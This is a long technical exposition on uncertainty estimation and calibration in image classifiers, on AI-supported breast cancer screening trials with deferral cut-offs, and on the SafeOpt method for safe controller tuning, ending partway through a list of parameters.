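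Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018), in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, proved that a common type of neural network can become more confident as its input gets less like the training data. These networks use the ReLU function, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero. As a result, the network divides the possible inputs into a finite number of regions, and within each region its score for each class is a linear function of the input.

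Multiplying all of an image's pixel values by a growing number α eventually moves the input into a region that it never leaves, because there are finitely many regions and each is convex. From then on, the gaps between the scores grow linearly with α. If scores of 4, 2 and 0 grow to 40, 20 and 0, the confidence rises from 86.7% to 99.9999998%. Temperature scaling with T = 2 lowers this only to 99.995%. For almost every starting input, the confidence approaches 100% under a mild condition that trained networks practically always meet.

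The theorem does not directly cover real images, whose pixel values have a maximum, so Hein and colleagues also measured confidence on valid images. They trained a network on CIFAR-10, which has ten classes of animals and vehicles. Its average confidence was 94.9% on ordinary test images, 80.0% on photographs of house numbers and 82.5% on random noise. Confidence fell on the unfamiliar images but stayed far above the 10% that would be appropriate when every class is wrong. When they adjusted the noise slightly to push the confidence up, it reached 100%.

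They then trained another network to assign equal probability to every class when shown noise, including noise adjusted in this way. Its confidence fell to 11.2% on adjusted noise and 26.3% on house numbers, with no loss of accuracy on the original task. On CIFAR-100, whose photographs look similar but show other kinds of objects, its confidence was 76.4%, the same as without this training. Similar-looking images are the more serious problem for a safety designer, because a car's camera is more likely to record an unusual vehicle than random dots. Rudner and Toner similarly point out that a medical scan classifier trained to report low confidence on common kinds of image damage may still fail on scans from another hospital's equipment.

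### Averaging over several networks

Networks that fit the training data equally well should make similar predictions on familiar images but may disagree on unfamiliar ones. Several methods use this disagreement to estimate epistemic uncertainty.

A deep ensemble is the simplest way to get a more reliable uncertainty estimate. The developer trains several networks on the same data, each from a different random starting point, and averages their probabilities. If three networks put the probability that an object is a pedestrian at 95%, 60% and 25%, the ensemble's probability is 60%, and the wide spread is a sign that the prediction may be unreliable. An ensemble of five networks needs five times the training, storage and computation of a single network.

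An ensemble's members can share an error because they usually have the same design and always learn from the same images. If every bicycle in those images has a rider, all five networks may come to depend on the rider and label a bicycle pushed by hand as something else with 95% confidence. Their average confidence is then 95% and the spread is zero.

Treating an ensemble's spread as a measured error is also a problem. Trivedi and Nord (2025), in *On the Need to Align Intent and Implementation in Uncertainty Quantification*, criticise physicists for reporting an ensemble's variance as "uncertainty" when nobody has shown that intervals based on it contain the true value as often as they should. The same criticism applies to a designer who uses the spread as σ in a lower confidence bound.

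Monte Carlo dropout makes one network act as many. Dropout randomly switches off some of the network's internal units or connections at each training step. Developers normally turn it off after training, but Monte Carlo dropout keeps it on. The system runs the same image through the network perhaps 50 times, with a different random selection switched off each time, then averages the results and measures their spread.

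Training a network for Monte Carlo dropout takes little more computation than usual, and there is only one network to store, but 50 passes take 50 times the computation of one, which matters in a car. Dietterich (2024), in *Uncertainty Quantification in Machine Learning*, warns that the method may underestimate epistemic uncertainty. This is unsurprising, since all the passes are variations on one trained network. Valdenegro-Toro (2026), in *Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, shows that a network trained on handwritten digits and using Monte Carlo dropout has very low uncertainty when classifying some pictures of clothing.

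A Bayesian neural network replaces each fixed weight with a probability distribution. The developer chooses a prior distribution p(w) over the weights w, and the training data D turn it into a posterior distribution p(w | D), which favors weights that fit the data. The prediction for an image x averages over all possible weights:

p(y | x, D) = ∫ p(y | x, w) p(w | D) dw

Nobody can compute this integral exactly for a modern network, so developers approximate it. Variational inference, for example, commonly gives each weight a mean and a standard deviation, which doubles the storage. It then draws random sets of weights to make predictions.

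### The 2019 test on corrupted images

Ovadia, Nado and colleagues (2019) compared these methods in *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?*, using images increasingly unlike the training data. They trained a 20-layer network on CIFAR-10 and a 50-layer one on ImageNet, then applied 16 kinds of corruption, such as blur, to the test images at five levels of intensity, producing 80 corrupted versions of each test set. The table gives the median and upper quartile of the calibration error across these versions.

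| Method | CIFAR-10 median | CIFAR-10 upper quartile | ImageNet median | ImageNet upper quartile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 0.127 | 0.288 | 0.102 | 0.164 |
| Temperature scaling | 0.049 | 0.180 | 0.072 | 0.129 |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 0.034 | 0.174 | 0.043 | 0.109 |
| Variational Bayesian network | 0.064 | 0.187 | not tested | not tested |
| Ensemble of ten | 0.037 | 0.110 | 0.032 | 0.053 |

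Every method got worse as the corruption increased. Temperature scaling worked well for mild damage, but on a quarter of the corrupted versions of CIFAR-10 its calibration error was 0.180 or more, higher than Guo and colleagues' uncorrected network had on clean CIFAR-100 images. The ensemble held up best under heavy damage. A single network with twice as many filters per layer was no better calibrated than the original, so the ensemble's advantage did not come simply from having more weights. Five members gave most of the benefit.

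The ranking was less clear for data other than photographs. In a test of predicting ad clicks, Ovadia and colleagues randomly changed some of the input data. Temperature scaling raised a single network's median calibration error from 0.097 to 0.113, and the ensemble, at 0.100, did no better than the single network. In another test, they trained classifiers on DNA from ten classes of bacteria, then tested them on a mix that included DNA from 60 other classes. Even with the best method, a system that acted alone whenever its confidence was at least 90% would have been wrong more than 35% of the time.

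The variational network did best on shifted data when tested on a simple set of handwritten digits, but Ovadia and colleagues found the method difficult to get working on ImageNet. These results left open whether Bayesian networks were a poor idea or had just been poorly approximated.

### When better Bayesian averaging makes things worse

Izmailov, Nicholson and colleagues (2021), in *Dangers of Bayesian Model Averaging under Covariate Shift*, used a much more accurate approximation called Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, which took several hours on eight data-centre processors even for a five-layer network. On clean CIFAR-10 images, a 20-layer Bayesian network was over 5 percentage points more accurate than an ordinarily trained one. On heavily pixelated images, it was right 44% of the time, compared with 69% for the ordinary network. On images of handwritten digits with fog added, one version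 of the Bayesian network did no better than random guessing, while an ensemble of ordinary networks was still more than 90% accurate.

They trace the problem to weights that the training data leave undetermined. In the digit images, the corner pixels are always black, so their value is zero. The network multiplies each corner pixel by a weight w, but w × 0 is zero for any w, so the training data contain no information about w. Its posterior distribution is therefore the same as its prior, and each network in the average has a random weight there. If fog then brightens the corners, these random weights add noise to every prediction. Ordinary training penalises large weights, which pushes the unused ones towards zero, so the network ignores the corners.

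In one sense the Bayesian network is right, because the training images don't show what a bright corner means. People know that it means nothing, and ordinary training happens to build in the same assumption. Izmailov and colleagues proposed a prior that keeps the weights on such inputs small, which made the Bayesian networks more robust to many kinds of shift. The accuracy figures show that a more faithful Bayesian calculation can be less safe if the prior is badly chosen. Cruder approximations and ensembles often avoid this failure because they don't leave the unused weights fully random. The accuracy figures alone don't show that the Bayesian networks were overconfident, since a network can be wrong often while reporting low confidence.

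### Measuring distance from the training data

A single network can also report high uncertainty whenever an image is far from anything in its training data. Many distance-aware models borrow from the Gaussian process, a statistical method that predicts both a value and a variance. In the simplest case there is one noiseless training example, and the starting variance is 1. For a new case at distance d from the example, a common version of the method gives

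variance = 1 − exp(−d² / ℓ²)

where ℓ is the distance over which cases count as similar. The variance is 0 at the example itself, 0.63 at a distance of ℓ and 0.98 at 2ℓ. Far from all the data it returns to 1, so this model cannot become more certain with distance, as a ReLU network can. Hein and colleagues proved a similar result for radial basis function networks, an older design whose scores depend on distances to the training examples. Far from all of them, the probabilities are nearly even.

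Distances between raw pixels are a poor measure of how similar two images are, because moving a photograph a few pixels sideways changes most of its pixel values. Distance-aware networks therefore usually measure distance between features, the numbers a network's later layers compute from an image. This needs only one network and one pass per image, plus further computation that grows with the cube of the number of reference points.

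A network trained to tell cats from trucks can discard information that does not help with that task, so an unfamiliar animal may end up with almost the same features as a cat. A method that estimates uncertainty from the distance between features will then give a low estimate. When Ovadia and colleagues put a Gaussian process on top of a CIFAR-10 network, it did no better than a variational method applied only to the last layer, which was about as badly calibrated as the ordinary network. A later design, the spectral-normalized neural Gaussian process, limits how much each layer can distort distances so that very different images keep different features.

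### Can a network separate noise from ignorance?

Ensembles and Bayesian networks seem able to divide uncertainty into its aleatoric and epistemic parts. *Reducing Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty through Multi-modal Data Acquisition* (2025) describes the usual calculation, which uses entropy, a measure of how spread out a set of probabilities is. The total uncertainty is the entropy of the ensemble's average prediction. The average entropy of the members' separate predictions counts as the aleatoric part, and the difference between the two is the epistemic part.

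Suppose an ensemble of two members classifies images into two classes. If one member gives probabilities of 90% and 10% and the other gives 10% and 90%, their average is 50% each, with an entropy of 1 bit. Each member's own entropy is 0.47 bits, so the epistemic part is the difference, 0.53 bits. If both members instead give 50% to each class, the total is again 1 bit, but all of it counts as aleatoric. That is correct if the image is too blurred for anyone to classify. If the image clearly shows something absent from the training data, the uncertainty comes from the members' ignorance and should count as epistemic.

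*Position* (2025), a paper about language-model agents, cites an experiment with an ensemble trained on ImageNet. The aleatoric estimates detected unfamiliar images about as well as the epistemic ones, though this should be an epistemic task. The epistemic estimates predicted where human labellers would disagree as well as the aleatoric ones, though this should be an aleatoric task. The paper concludes that the two kinds of uncertainty often cannot be separated.

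The noise and epistemic parts of uncertainty are linked even in linear regression, where Dietterich writes the half-width of a prediction interval as tσ√(1 + d). Here σ is the estimated noise, t sets the confidence level, and d is larger for cases farther from the training data and shrinks as data accumulate. Because σ multiplies the whole root, including the epistemic term d, an error in the noise estimate also distorts the epistemic part. A statistician can still work out both parts if the linear model is correct, but has no such assurance with a neural network.

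Other researchers think that better training can solve the problem. *Cooperative Variance Estimation and Bayesian Neural Networks* (2025) trains one network to predict the average answer, then a second to predict the noise around it, and finally a Bayesian network. *HybridFlow* (2025) reports that its two uncertainty estimates had the lowest or nearly the lowest correlation among the methods it compared on three numerical datasets. But low correlation is weak evidence that the estimates are correctly separated, because two random numbers would also be uncorrelated. Correct estimates could even be correlated, since the noisy cases in real data may also be the ones with few examples.

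Wizgall, Tirpitz and Seiler (2026), in *A Ground-Truth Framework for Uncertainty Disentanglement with Posterior Risk*, ran a stronger test by comparing the estimates with known amounts of each kind of uncertainty. The spectral-normalized Gaussian process was one of the two methods whose estimates came closest. Most of the others measured how much plausible predictions varied but missed bias, the error those predictions share. Ensembles have the same weakness when all their members are wrong in the same way. Researchers still define the two terms differently, so a method can succeed under one definition and fail under another.

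On present evidence, some methods can separate the two kinds of uncertainty reasonably well where the truth is known, but a developer should not rely on this separation for an ordinary classifier facing unfamiliar images. Many safety decisions do not need it. *Position* suggests starting from the task and, for abstention, letting either estimate stop the system from answering. The separation matters more when a developer is choosing between collecting more images and buying a better camera, where a mistake usually wastes money rather than endangering lives.

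### Retests on pretrained networks

Most developers now build an image classifier by taking a pretrained network, often called a foundation model, that has learned from a very large collection of images, and fine-tuning it on their own. Hekler, Kuhn and Buettner (2025), in *Beyond Overconfidence*, found that some of these networks are underconfident, the opposite of the fault Guo and colleagues reported. ConvNeXt, a pretrained network from 2022, classified 86.2% of ImageNet test images correctly, but its confidence was too low, which gave it a calibration error of 0.094. Temperature scaling cut that error to 0.016.

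Under distribution shift, the older networks in the study became more overconfident, as in 2019, while the newer ones became better calibrated. On a second set of ImageNet photographs, gathered later by the same procedure, calibration error rose by 0.016 to 0.051 for the older networks and fell by 0.022 to 0.037 for the newer ones. Shift also raised the newer networks' confidence relative to their accuracy, but they had started out underconfident, so the two errors partly cancelled. Their calibration improved for this reason, not because they had become better at judging unfamiliar images.

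Their underconfidence acted as an unplanned safety margin, which temperature scaling can remove. Suppose a network is right 86% of the time on clean images with an average confidence of 77%, and right 70% of the time on damaged images with an average confidence of 68%. Tuning the temperature on clean images raises confidence on those images to 86%, but may also raise confidence on damaged images to 78%. The network is then well calibrated on clean images but 8 points overconfident on damaged ones, where it had been 2 points underconfident. Hekler and colleagues measured this effect in a pretrained network called EVA. Temperature scaling raised its calibration error by 0.018 and 0.034 at the two highest levels of corruption.

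The improvement did not carry over to medicine. Hekler and colleagues fine-tuned ConvNeXt and another newer network on photographs of skin lesions, then corrupted the test images. Calibration error rose along with classification error, as it had in the old experiments. The researchers attribute the good ImageNet results mainly to pretraining on huge numbers of similar images, an advantage that a hospital's classifier does not have.

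*Where are we with calibration under dataset shift in image classification?* (Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) tested classifiers on shifts that occur in practice instead of artificial damage. It covered 420 models trained for eight tasks, including reading mammograms from a different scanner and recognising animals photographed in new places. Classifiers fine-tuned from foundation models were substantially better calibrated under shift than those trained from scratch, including on the medical tasks. This is compatible with the skin-lesion result, since a pretrained network can get worse under shift and still do better than one without pretraining.

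Ensembles again improved calibration, even with only three members. The best results came from fine-tuning foundation models, applying temperature scaling to each one, and then averaging them. Scaling the members before averaging worked better under shift than scaling the average. Some more complicated methods designed for shift offered no clear advantage over these simple ones.

Roschewitz and colleagues found a simple way to reduce a single network's calibration error under shift. To the images used for choosing the temperature, they added about a tenth as many pictures of textures, unrelated to any of the tasks. This often increased calibration error on familiar images. Temperature scaling adjusts only one number, the temperature T, so the textures must have worked by changing T, presumably by raising it and making the network less confident about everything. That would make the network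 more cautious without improving its recognition of strange images, but it may be worthwhile where overconfidence is the more harmful mistake. With ensembles, the textures often made calibration worse even under shift.

The results for satellite images are less encouraging. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) tested satellite-image foundation models on pictures with added clouds. Under heavy cloud, one model's calibration error was 0.400 before temperature scaling and 0.403 after. Ensembles helped but left large errors. Replacing the final layer with a Gaussian process roughly halved overconfidence under heavy cloud at similar accuracy. This supports the distance-aware approach, although it did not restore good calibration.

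New methods continue to appear, but their tests are not always demanding. *Do Not Train Away Uncertainty* (2026) proposes a training method that had lower calibration error than most alternatives at every level of shift, but its image test used the same kind of corrupted CIFAR pictures as the 2019 comparison. Even the broader studies by Hekler and colleagues and Roschewitz and colleagues used pretrained networks from the early 2020s, so they don't show how well the largest current models would do.

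Pretraining and ensembles have reduced overconfidence on unfamiliar images, and in some cases turned it into underconfidence, but no method keeps a classifier calibrated under every shift. The most dependable correction is still to collect labelled images from the new conditions and measure the error there. A hospital with a new scanner can do this by having doctors read the first few hundred scans before it relies on the classifier, but a self-driving car has to react to an unfamiliar object before anyone can label images of it.

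## Breast cancer screening: letting the model decide only when it is confident

Software that is unsure about a mammogram, an X-ray of the breast, can leave it to a radiologist, because the answer isn't needed within milliseconds. Screening programmes have good reason to want such software, because many countries are short of radiologists. In much of Europe two radiologists read every mammogram, although only about six women in a thousand turn out to have cancer.

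### Two cut-offs and a middle band

Selective prediction means a model decides only the cases it is confident about and defers the rest. In mammography, the model gives each examination a score for how suspicious it looks, and the designer picks two cut-offs. The software classifies examinations below the lower cut-off as normal, raises an alarm for those above the upper one, and leaves the cases in between to radiologists.

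Suppose the software scores 10,000 examinations from 0 to 1, and 60 of the women have cancer. With the upper cut-off at 0.95, the software raises an alarm for 150 women, 30 of whom have cancer. The table shows what happens to the remaining women as the lower cut-off changes. All the counts are invented.

| Lower cut-off | Cleared by the software | Cancers among them | Left to radiologists |
|---|---|---|---|
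| 0.1 | 3,000 | 0 | 6,850 |
| 0.2 | 5,000 | 1 | 4,850 |
| 0.3 | 7,000 | 3 | 2,850 |
| 0.4 | 8,500 | 8 | 1,350 |

Moving the lower cut-off from 0.1 to 0.2 spares the radiologists 2,000 examinations but clears one more woman with cancer, while moving it from 0.3 to 0.4 spares them only 1,500 and clears another five. The actual increase in missed cancers is somewhat smaller, because radiologists would have missed some of these too. If lowering the upper cut-off to 0.9 adds 150 alarms and 6 of those women have cancer, the other 144 face needless tests.

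For comparison, the maker of Transpara, a commercial program, expects 0.25 cancers per 1,000 examinations in its low-risk band, 4 in the intermediate band and 167 in the elevated band, according to *Real-world performance of a Food and Drug Administration–approved artificial intelligence tool*.

The scores only have to rank the examinations well. They need not be calibrated probabilities, since the designer can use past cases to see what errors each cut-off would have caused. Researchers sometimes choose a cut-off to meet a workload target instead. *Artificial intelligence in breast cancer screening*, a meta-analysis, describes a 2023 simulation whose designers chose the lower cut-off in advance so that it would clear about half of all examinations. Such a target determines how much reading the software saves, but it does not limit how many examinations with cancer the software clears.

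### PRAIM: radiologists choose when to use the software

*Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025) reports on a system with two cut-offs in routine use. The study, PRAIM, covered 461,818 women aged 50 to 69 at 12 German screening sites between July 2021 and February 2023. The developers of the Vara MG software had set the cut-offs using older German mammograms, so that it would mark about 60% of examinations as normal and raise an alert for about 1.5%. During the study it marked 56.7% as normal and raised an alert for 1.5%.

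Two radiologists read every mammogram, and the software never decided a case alone. Its "normal" label appeared in the radiologists' list of cases. The alert, called the safety net, appeared only after a radiologist had found nothing suspicious in an examination that the software rated highly suspicious. It marked the suspicious area and prompted the radiologist to reconsider.

Two radiologists read each examination, and each chose whether to use the viewer with AI support. The AI group was the 260,739 women for whom at least one radiologist used it, and the control group was the other 201,079. After statistical adjustment, radiologists found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women in the AI group and 5.7 in the control group, an increase of 17.6% (95% confidence interval 5.7% to 30.8%). They recalled 37.4 women per 1,000 for further tests in the AI group and 38.3 in the control group, a difference that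 could be due to chance. The alert appeared 2,233 times. Radiologists accepted it 1,077 times, and 204 of those women had cancer.

More than half of the additional cancers were ductal carcinoma in situ, abnormal cells that have not spread beyond the milk ducts. Some of these cases would never have harmed the woman, so finding them can lead to unnecessary treatment. The rate of invasive cancer rose only from 4.8 to 5.2 per 1,000, an increase that could be due to chance.

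The evidence on workload is less direct. Radiologists spent an average of 39 seconds on examinations marked normal and 67 seconds on the others, but normal examinations may be quicker to read anyway, and the study could not time the control group. Eisemann and colleagues also calculated that leaving the examinations marked normal unread would have cut reading by 56.7% and recalls by 15.0%, with detection still 16.7% above the control group. The calculation subtracts the few cancers that radiologists found among these examinations, but it cannot account for any that both the model and the radiologists missed.

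Because PRAIM was an observational study, its two groups may have differed for reasons other than the software. Some radiologists used the AI viewer to read the examinations the software had marked normal, then switched to their usual viewer for the rest, partly because it had better zoom functions. The control group therefore contained more suspicious cases. Eisemann and colleagues corrected for this by weighting the examinations according to the software's label and the radiologists who read them.

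The detection rates before that correction were 6.4 and 6.0 per 1,000, so more than half of the reported difference comes from the adjustment. The researchers checked their method with a placebo intervention, which should have had no effect, and found a difference of only 0.8%. But the confidence interval ran from −9.9% to 11.6%, so a considerable bias could remain. The adjustment also cannot account for factors that nobody recorded, such as radiologists choosing the AI viewer when they had more time.

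### MASAI: one reader or two

The Swedish MASAI trial avoided this problem by randomly assigning 105,934 women to AI-supported screening or to the usual two readers. *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) describes the procedure. The software, Transpara, gave each examination a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read examinations with scores of 1 to 9, and two read those with a score of 10. Examinations that the software failed to process went to the usual two readers. The software also highlighted suspicious areas in examinations scoring 8 or more, but the radiologists switched these marks on only at the end of their own reading.

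Radiologists found 338 cancers in the AI group and 262 in the control group, or 6.4 and 5.0 per 1,000 women. They did 44.2% fewer readings in the AI group, and false positives were almost equal, at 772 with AI and 765 without. Of the 76 additional cancers, 53 were invasive, and the number of low-grade in situ cancers did not rise.

A safety assessment also needs to count the cancers that screening missed. In *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*, Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026) report the rate of interval cancers, which doctors diagnosed between screening rounds or within two years of the last one. There were 1.55 per 1,000 women in the AI group and 1.76 in the control group, a ratio of 0.88 with a confidence interval of 0.65 to 1.18. The researchers had decided beforehand to accept the new procedure if they could rule out an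 increase of more than 20%. The result just meets that standard, but it doesn't show that AI support reduces interval cancers.

Sensitivity, the share of all these cancers that screening found, was 80.5% with AI and 73.8% without. Specificity, the share of women without cancer whom screening cleared, was 98.5% in both groups. The rates imply about 82 interval cancers with AI and 93 without, so screening with AI found 76 more cancers but was followed by only about 11 fewer interval cancers. Many of the other additional cancers would probably have been found at the next screening, and some might never have caused symptoms, but all of them raise the measured sensitivity.

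MASAI is still the best evidence that screening programs can safely use a risk score to choose which mammograms need only one reader. But the radiologists in the trial also saw the scores and the areas the software had marked, so a clinic that copied only the rule about one or two readers might get worse results. At least one radiologist read every woman's mammogram, so the trial did not test letting the software clear anyone alone.

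A high AI score can also lead to an extra test instead of an extra reader. *AI-based selection of individuals for supplemental MRI in population-based breast cancer screening* describes another Swedish trial, which was open to women whose mammogram was negative but whose AI score was in the top 6.9%. Researchers randomly assigned participants to have an MRI scan or not. Hall (2026), in *Can AI Risk Prediction Optimize the Use of Supplemental MRI*, reports that "early detection failure" was less than a fifth as common among those who had the scan. The trial supports scanning women above the cut-off, but it cannot show whether 6.9% was the best cut-off, because no women with lower scores took part.

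### Learning when to defer

Radiologists may do no better than the model on cases where it is unsure, and a fixed middle band doesn't account for this. *Enhancing the reliability and accuracy of AI-enabled diagnosis* (Dvijotham, Winkens and colleagues, 2022) therefore introduces CoDoC, a system that learns from past cases when to rely on the model and when on the clinician. For each past case, it needs only the model's score, the clinician's opinion and the true outcome, not the image or access to the model's inner workings.

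Take a narrow range of scores in which the model's own verdict is "healthy". Let c be the share of all women with cancer who had scores in this range and whose cancer clinicians caught. Let f be the share of all healthy women who had scores in this range and whom clinicians wrongly recalled. Deferring these cases gains the cancers in c but adds the false alarms in f, so it is worthwhile when

λc > (1 − λ)f

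where λ, a number between 0 and 1, is the weight the designer gives to sensitivity and 1 − λ is the weight on specificity. With λ = 0.5, CoDoC would defer a range with c = 3% and f = 1%, but not one with c = 0.1% and f = 1%. Where the model's verdict is "cancer", deferring gains the false alarms that clinicians would dismiss and loses the cancers they would miss.

A designer could also try every pair of cut-offs on past cases and keep the best. But when those cases include few cancers, many pairs do equally well there and perform differently on new cases. CoDoC smooths the data across neighbouring scores, which usually leaves one best band. The two methods gave nearly identical results on large datasets, but CoDoC did better on a small American one.

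Dvijotham and colleagues simulated the use of CoDoC on the records of 25,856 British women, with deferred cases going to two readers and, if needed, an arbitrator. CoDoC found as many cancers as the usual procedure with 25% fewer false positives, and cut the number of readings per woman from 2.1 to 0.7. Unlike PRAIM and MASAI, it would leave most examinations to the software alone. But the simulation used opinions that radiologists had given in ordinary screening, and they might judge cases differently if they knew they were seeing only those the software had deferred.

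Deferral does not always help. Dvijotham and colleagues also tried CoDoC with five commercial programs that look for signs of tuberculosis in chest X-rays, and it improved three of them. For the two most accurate programs, they showed that no rule using the score could have helped much, even one fitted to the test cases. These two programs were already much better than the radiologists, and their scores did not show which cases a radiologist would judge better.

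### When the software says "normal"

Radiologists may look less carefully at a mammogram that the software has marked as normal. If so, their check is no longer independent, and they are more likely to miss the software's mistakes. *Developing, purchasing, implementing and monitoring AI tools in radiology*, a joint statement by five radiology societies, cites a mammography experiment in which even the most experienced readers did significantly worse when a supposed AI system suggested the wrong category.

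*The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates* describes a simulation in which trainee radiologists received incorrect risk estimates. In 19.4% of the cases they had categorised correctly, they still changed the patient's management to follow the estimate. The wrong advice in both experiments was deliberate, so the results show that software can mislead radiologists, but not how often this happens in screening.

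PRAIM's figures allow a rough check of whether radiologists read less carefully when the AI marks an examination normal. In the AI group, radiologists found 20 cancers among 154,891 examinations marked normal, or 1.3 per 10,000. In the control group, they found 25 among 107,164, or 2.3 per 10,000. Less careful reading could explain the gap, but with so few cancers, so could chance. At the control group's rate, radiologists would have found about 16 more cancers in the AI group, far fewer than the 204 they found after accepting an alert.

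Designers can reduce the problem by having radiologists judge the image first, as PRAIM did with its alerts and MASAI with its marks. But MASAI showed the risk score from the start, because Hernström and colleagues wanted radiologists to be less ready to recall low-risk women and more ready to recall high-risk ones. The score's influence should therefore be judged by its outcome, and interval cancers did not rise measurably. The radiologists also did not simply obey the software. They were told to recall women in the highest-risk group, roughly the top 1%, unless the finding was an obvious false alarm, yet they recalled only 38.9% of them. However, the trial enrolled women for 20 months, and radiologists may become less careful after years of seeing "normal" labels that are almost always right.

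### When a cut-off no longer fits

A cut-off that works at one hospital may not suit another's scanners and patients. The makers of MASAI's software had set it to give about 10% of examinations a score of 10, but it gave that score to only 7.2%. Updates can also change what a score means. In Norwegian data, *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading* found that a newer version of the same software gave the top score to 93.5% of the cancers found at screening, compared with 87.1% for the older version.

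In *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening*, Kelly, Wilson and colleagues (2026) saw a larger shift when they ran Google's mammography model at two London screening services in late 2023 and early 2024. The model did not affect patients' care. The researchers had chosen a cut-off for each service using mammograms from around 2016, and wanted the model's recall rate to be at most 2 percentage points above the first human reader's. After about two weeks they checked the rates and raised both cut-offs.

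| Service | Model's recall rate before | First reader before | Model's recall rate after | First reader after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 11.3% | 3.8% | 6.7% | 4.7% |
| 2 | 12.3% | 5.3% | 10.0% | 4.7% |

The reset brought the first service to the limit but left the second well above it. The model was still as good at ranking cancers above healthy breasts as it had been on the older images, so the main problem was the cut-offs. New equipment was one likely cause. In the older data, the model would have recalled 10.9% of women examined on a newer scanner, compared with 6.3% on an older one from the same manufacturer.

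These results support the objection, but they also show that a hospital can often correct the fault without retraining the model. Dvijotham and colleagues took a similar approach when a mammography model was less accurate on patients from an American centre. They kept the model unchanged and used 8,783 local examinations, 139 of them with cancer, to train a new deferral rule for CoDoC. Combining the model with the radiologists was then more accurate than using either alone.

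Monitoring the model is harder than resetting its cut-off. Recall rates are available within weeks, but they may rise because a new scanner has inflated the scores or because more of the women have cancer. Raising the cut-off is the right response to inflated scores, but it is dangerous if more women have cancer. Comparing the model with human readers of the same images helps to distinguish the two causes, which is a reason to keep two human readers for a while after any change of equipment.

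Missed cancers may take years to appear, since British women normally wait three years between screenings. Cancers found by screening also accumulate slowly. Kelly and colleagues, whose whole London trial included 73 cancers, estimate that measuring sensitivity to within 5 percentage points for one group of women takes 150 to 200 cancers, or about 10,000 to 15,000 examinations.

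## Tuning a robot's controller without unsafe trials: SafeOpt

A hospital can test a new cut-off on old mammograms before any patient depends on it. An engineer tuning a new robot usually has no such records and has to run the robot to find out how well a setting works. A bad setting can wreck the machine or injure someone during the trial.

The settings are numbers in the robot's controller, the software that turns measurements of position and speed into commands for the motors. On a drone, one number might determine how hard the drone corrects position errors, and another how strongly it damps its movements. Let f(x) be the robot's performance with settings x. The engineer doesn't know f and can only measure it, with some noise, one trial at a time. The engineer wants to find the x with the highest f(x) without ever trying one for which f(x) is below a safety threshold h.

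The best-known method for tuning a controller without unsafe trials is SafeOpt, which Sui and colleagues introduced in 2015. It uses lower confidence bounds to decide which settings are safe to try. It has a mathematical proof of safety, but the proof depends on a number that engineers rarely know.

### Gaussian processes

SafeOpt gets its estimates from a Gaussian process, the statistical method that some distance-aware image classifiers also use. A Gaussian process treats the unknown performances as random quantities that vary together, so that similar settings probably perform alike. The engineer describes how alike with a kernel k(x, x′), the assumed covariance between the performances of two settings. A common choice is

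k(x, x′) = exp(−d² / 2ℓ²)

where d is the distance between the settings and ℓ, the length scale, determines how quickly the similarity fades. This kernel is 1 for identical settings, 0.61 at a distance of ℓ and 0.14 at 2ℓ.

Suppose that before any trial the estimate is 0 everywhere, with a standard deviation of 1. The engineer then measures a performance of exactly 1.0 at one setting. At any other setting, the new estimate is k and its standard deviation is √(1 − k²). A setting 0.3ℓ away has an estimate of 0.96 with a standard deviation of 0.29. A setting 2ℓ away has an estimate of 0.14 with a standard deviation of 0.99, so the engineer has learned almost nothing about it from the trial.

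With several noisy measurements, the estimate μ and variance σ² are

μ(x) = k(x)ᵀ (K + λI)⁻¹ y

σ²(x) = k(x, x) − k(x)ᵀ (K + λI)⁻¹ k(x)

Here y lists the measured values, K holds the kernel values between the settings already tried, k(x) holds the kernel values between x and those settings, I is the identity matrix, and λ is the assumed noise variance. The second formula does not contain y, so the uncertainty depends on where the engineer has measured and on the chosen kernel. Surprising results do not increase it unless someone changes the kernel.

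### From a safe start to the next trial

In *Bayesian Optimization with Safety Constraints*, Berkenkamp, Krause and Schoellig (2016) extended SafeOpt to several safety constraints at once and tested it on a drone. The method needs at least one setting that the engineer already knows is safe, perhaps from a simulation, but that setting can perform poorly.

After each trial, SafeOpt calculates a lower bound μ − βσ and an upper bound μ + βσ for every setting on a grid. The factor β sets the degree of caution. In the original version, a new setting x′ joins the safe set if some setting x already in the set has a lower bound high enough that

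lower bound at x − L·d(x, x′) ≥ h

where L is a limit on how steeply performance can change. Berkenkamp and colleagues found L hard to specify and left it out in practice, counting a setting as safe if its own lower bound was at least h. After the single exact measurement of 1.0 above, with h = 0 and β = 2, this makes all settings within 0.47ℓ safe.

SafeOpt then chooses which safe setting to try next. A safe setting is a candidate if it could be the best, meaning that its upper bound is at least as high as the highest lower bound of any safe setting. It is also a candidate if a result as good as its upper bound would enlarge the safe set. SafeOpt tries the candidate with the widest gap between its bounds. Early on, this is usually a setting at the edge of the safe set. Later trials increasingly concentrate on the settings that perform best. Because the safe set grows outwards from its starting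 point, SafeOpt may never find a better setting that lies beyond a band of unsafe ones.

In the drone experiment, SafeOpt tuned two numbers that controlled how the drone moved one metre sideways. The allowed range deliberately included values certain to cause a crash. With β = 2, none of the 30 trials fell below the threshold, and the final controller was much faster and smoother than the first. In a second experiment, the same search without its safety constraint eventually tried an unsafe setting. These results show the method can work on a real machine, but 30 trials are too few to show that it rarely fails. If each trial had a 5% chance of being unsafe, all 30 would still be safe about a fifth of the time.

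### What the factor has to cover

The proof of safety requires the bounds to hold for every setting and after every trial. Fiedler, Menn and colleagues (2024), in *On Safety in Safe Bayesian Optimization*, recommend a version of the factor that the software can calculate from the data:

β = B + (R/√λ) · √(G + 2 ln(1/δ))

- δ is the accepted probability that the bounds fail anywhere, at any time. For δ = 1%, the term 2 ln(1/δ) is 9.2.
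- R limits the noise, whose tails must be no heavier than those of a Gaussian distribution with standard deviation R.
- G = ln det(I + K/λ) measures how much the trials so far could reveal about the function. It grows with each trial, and more slowly when the trials are close together.
- B is an assumed upper limit on how irregular the unknown function is.

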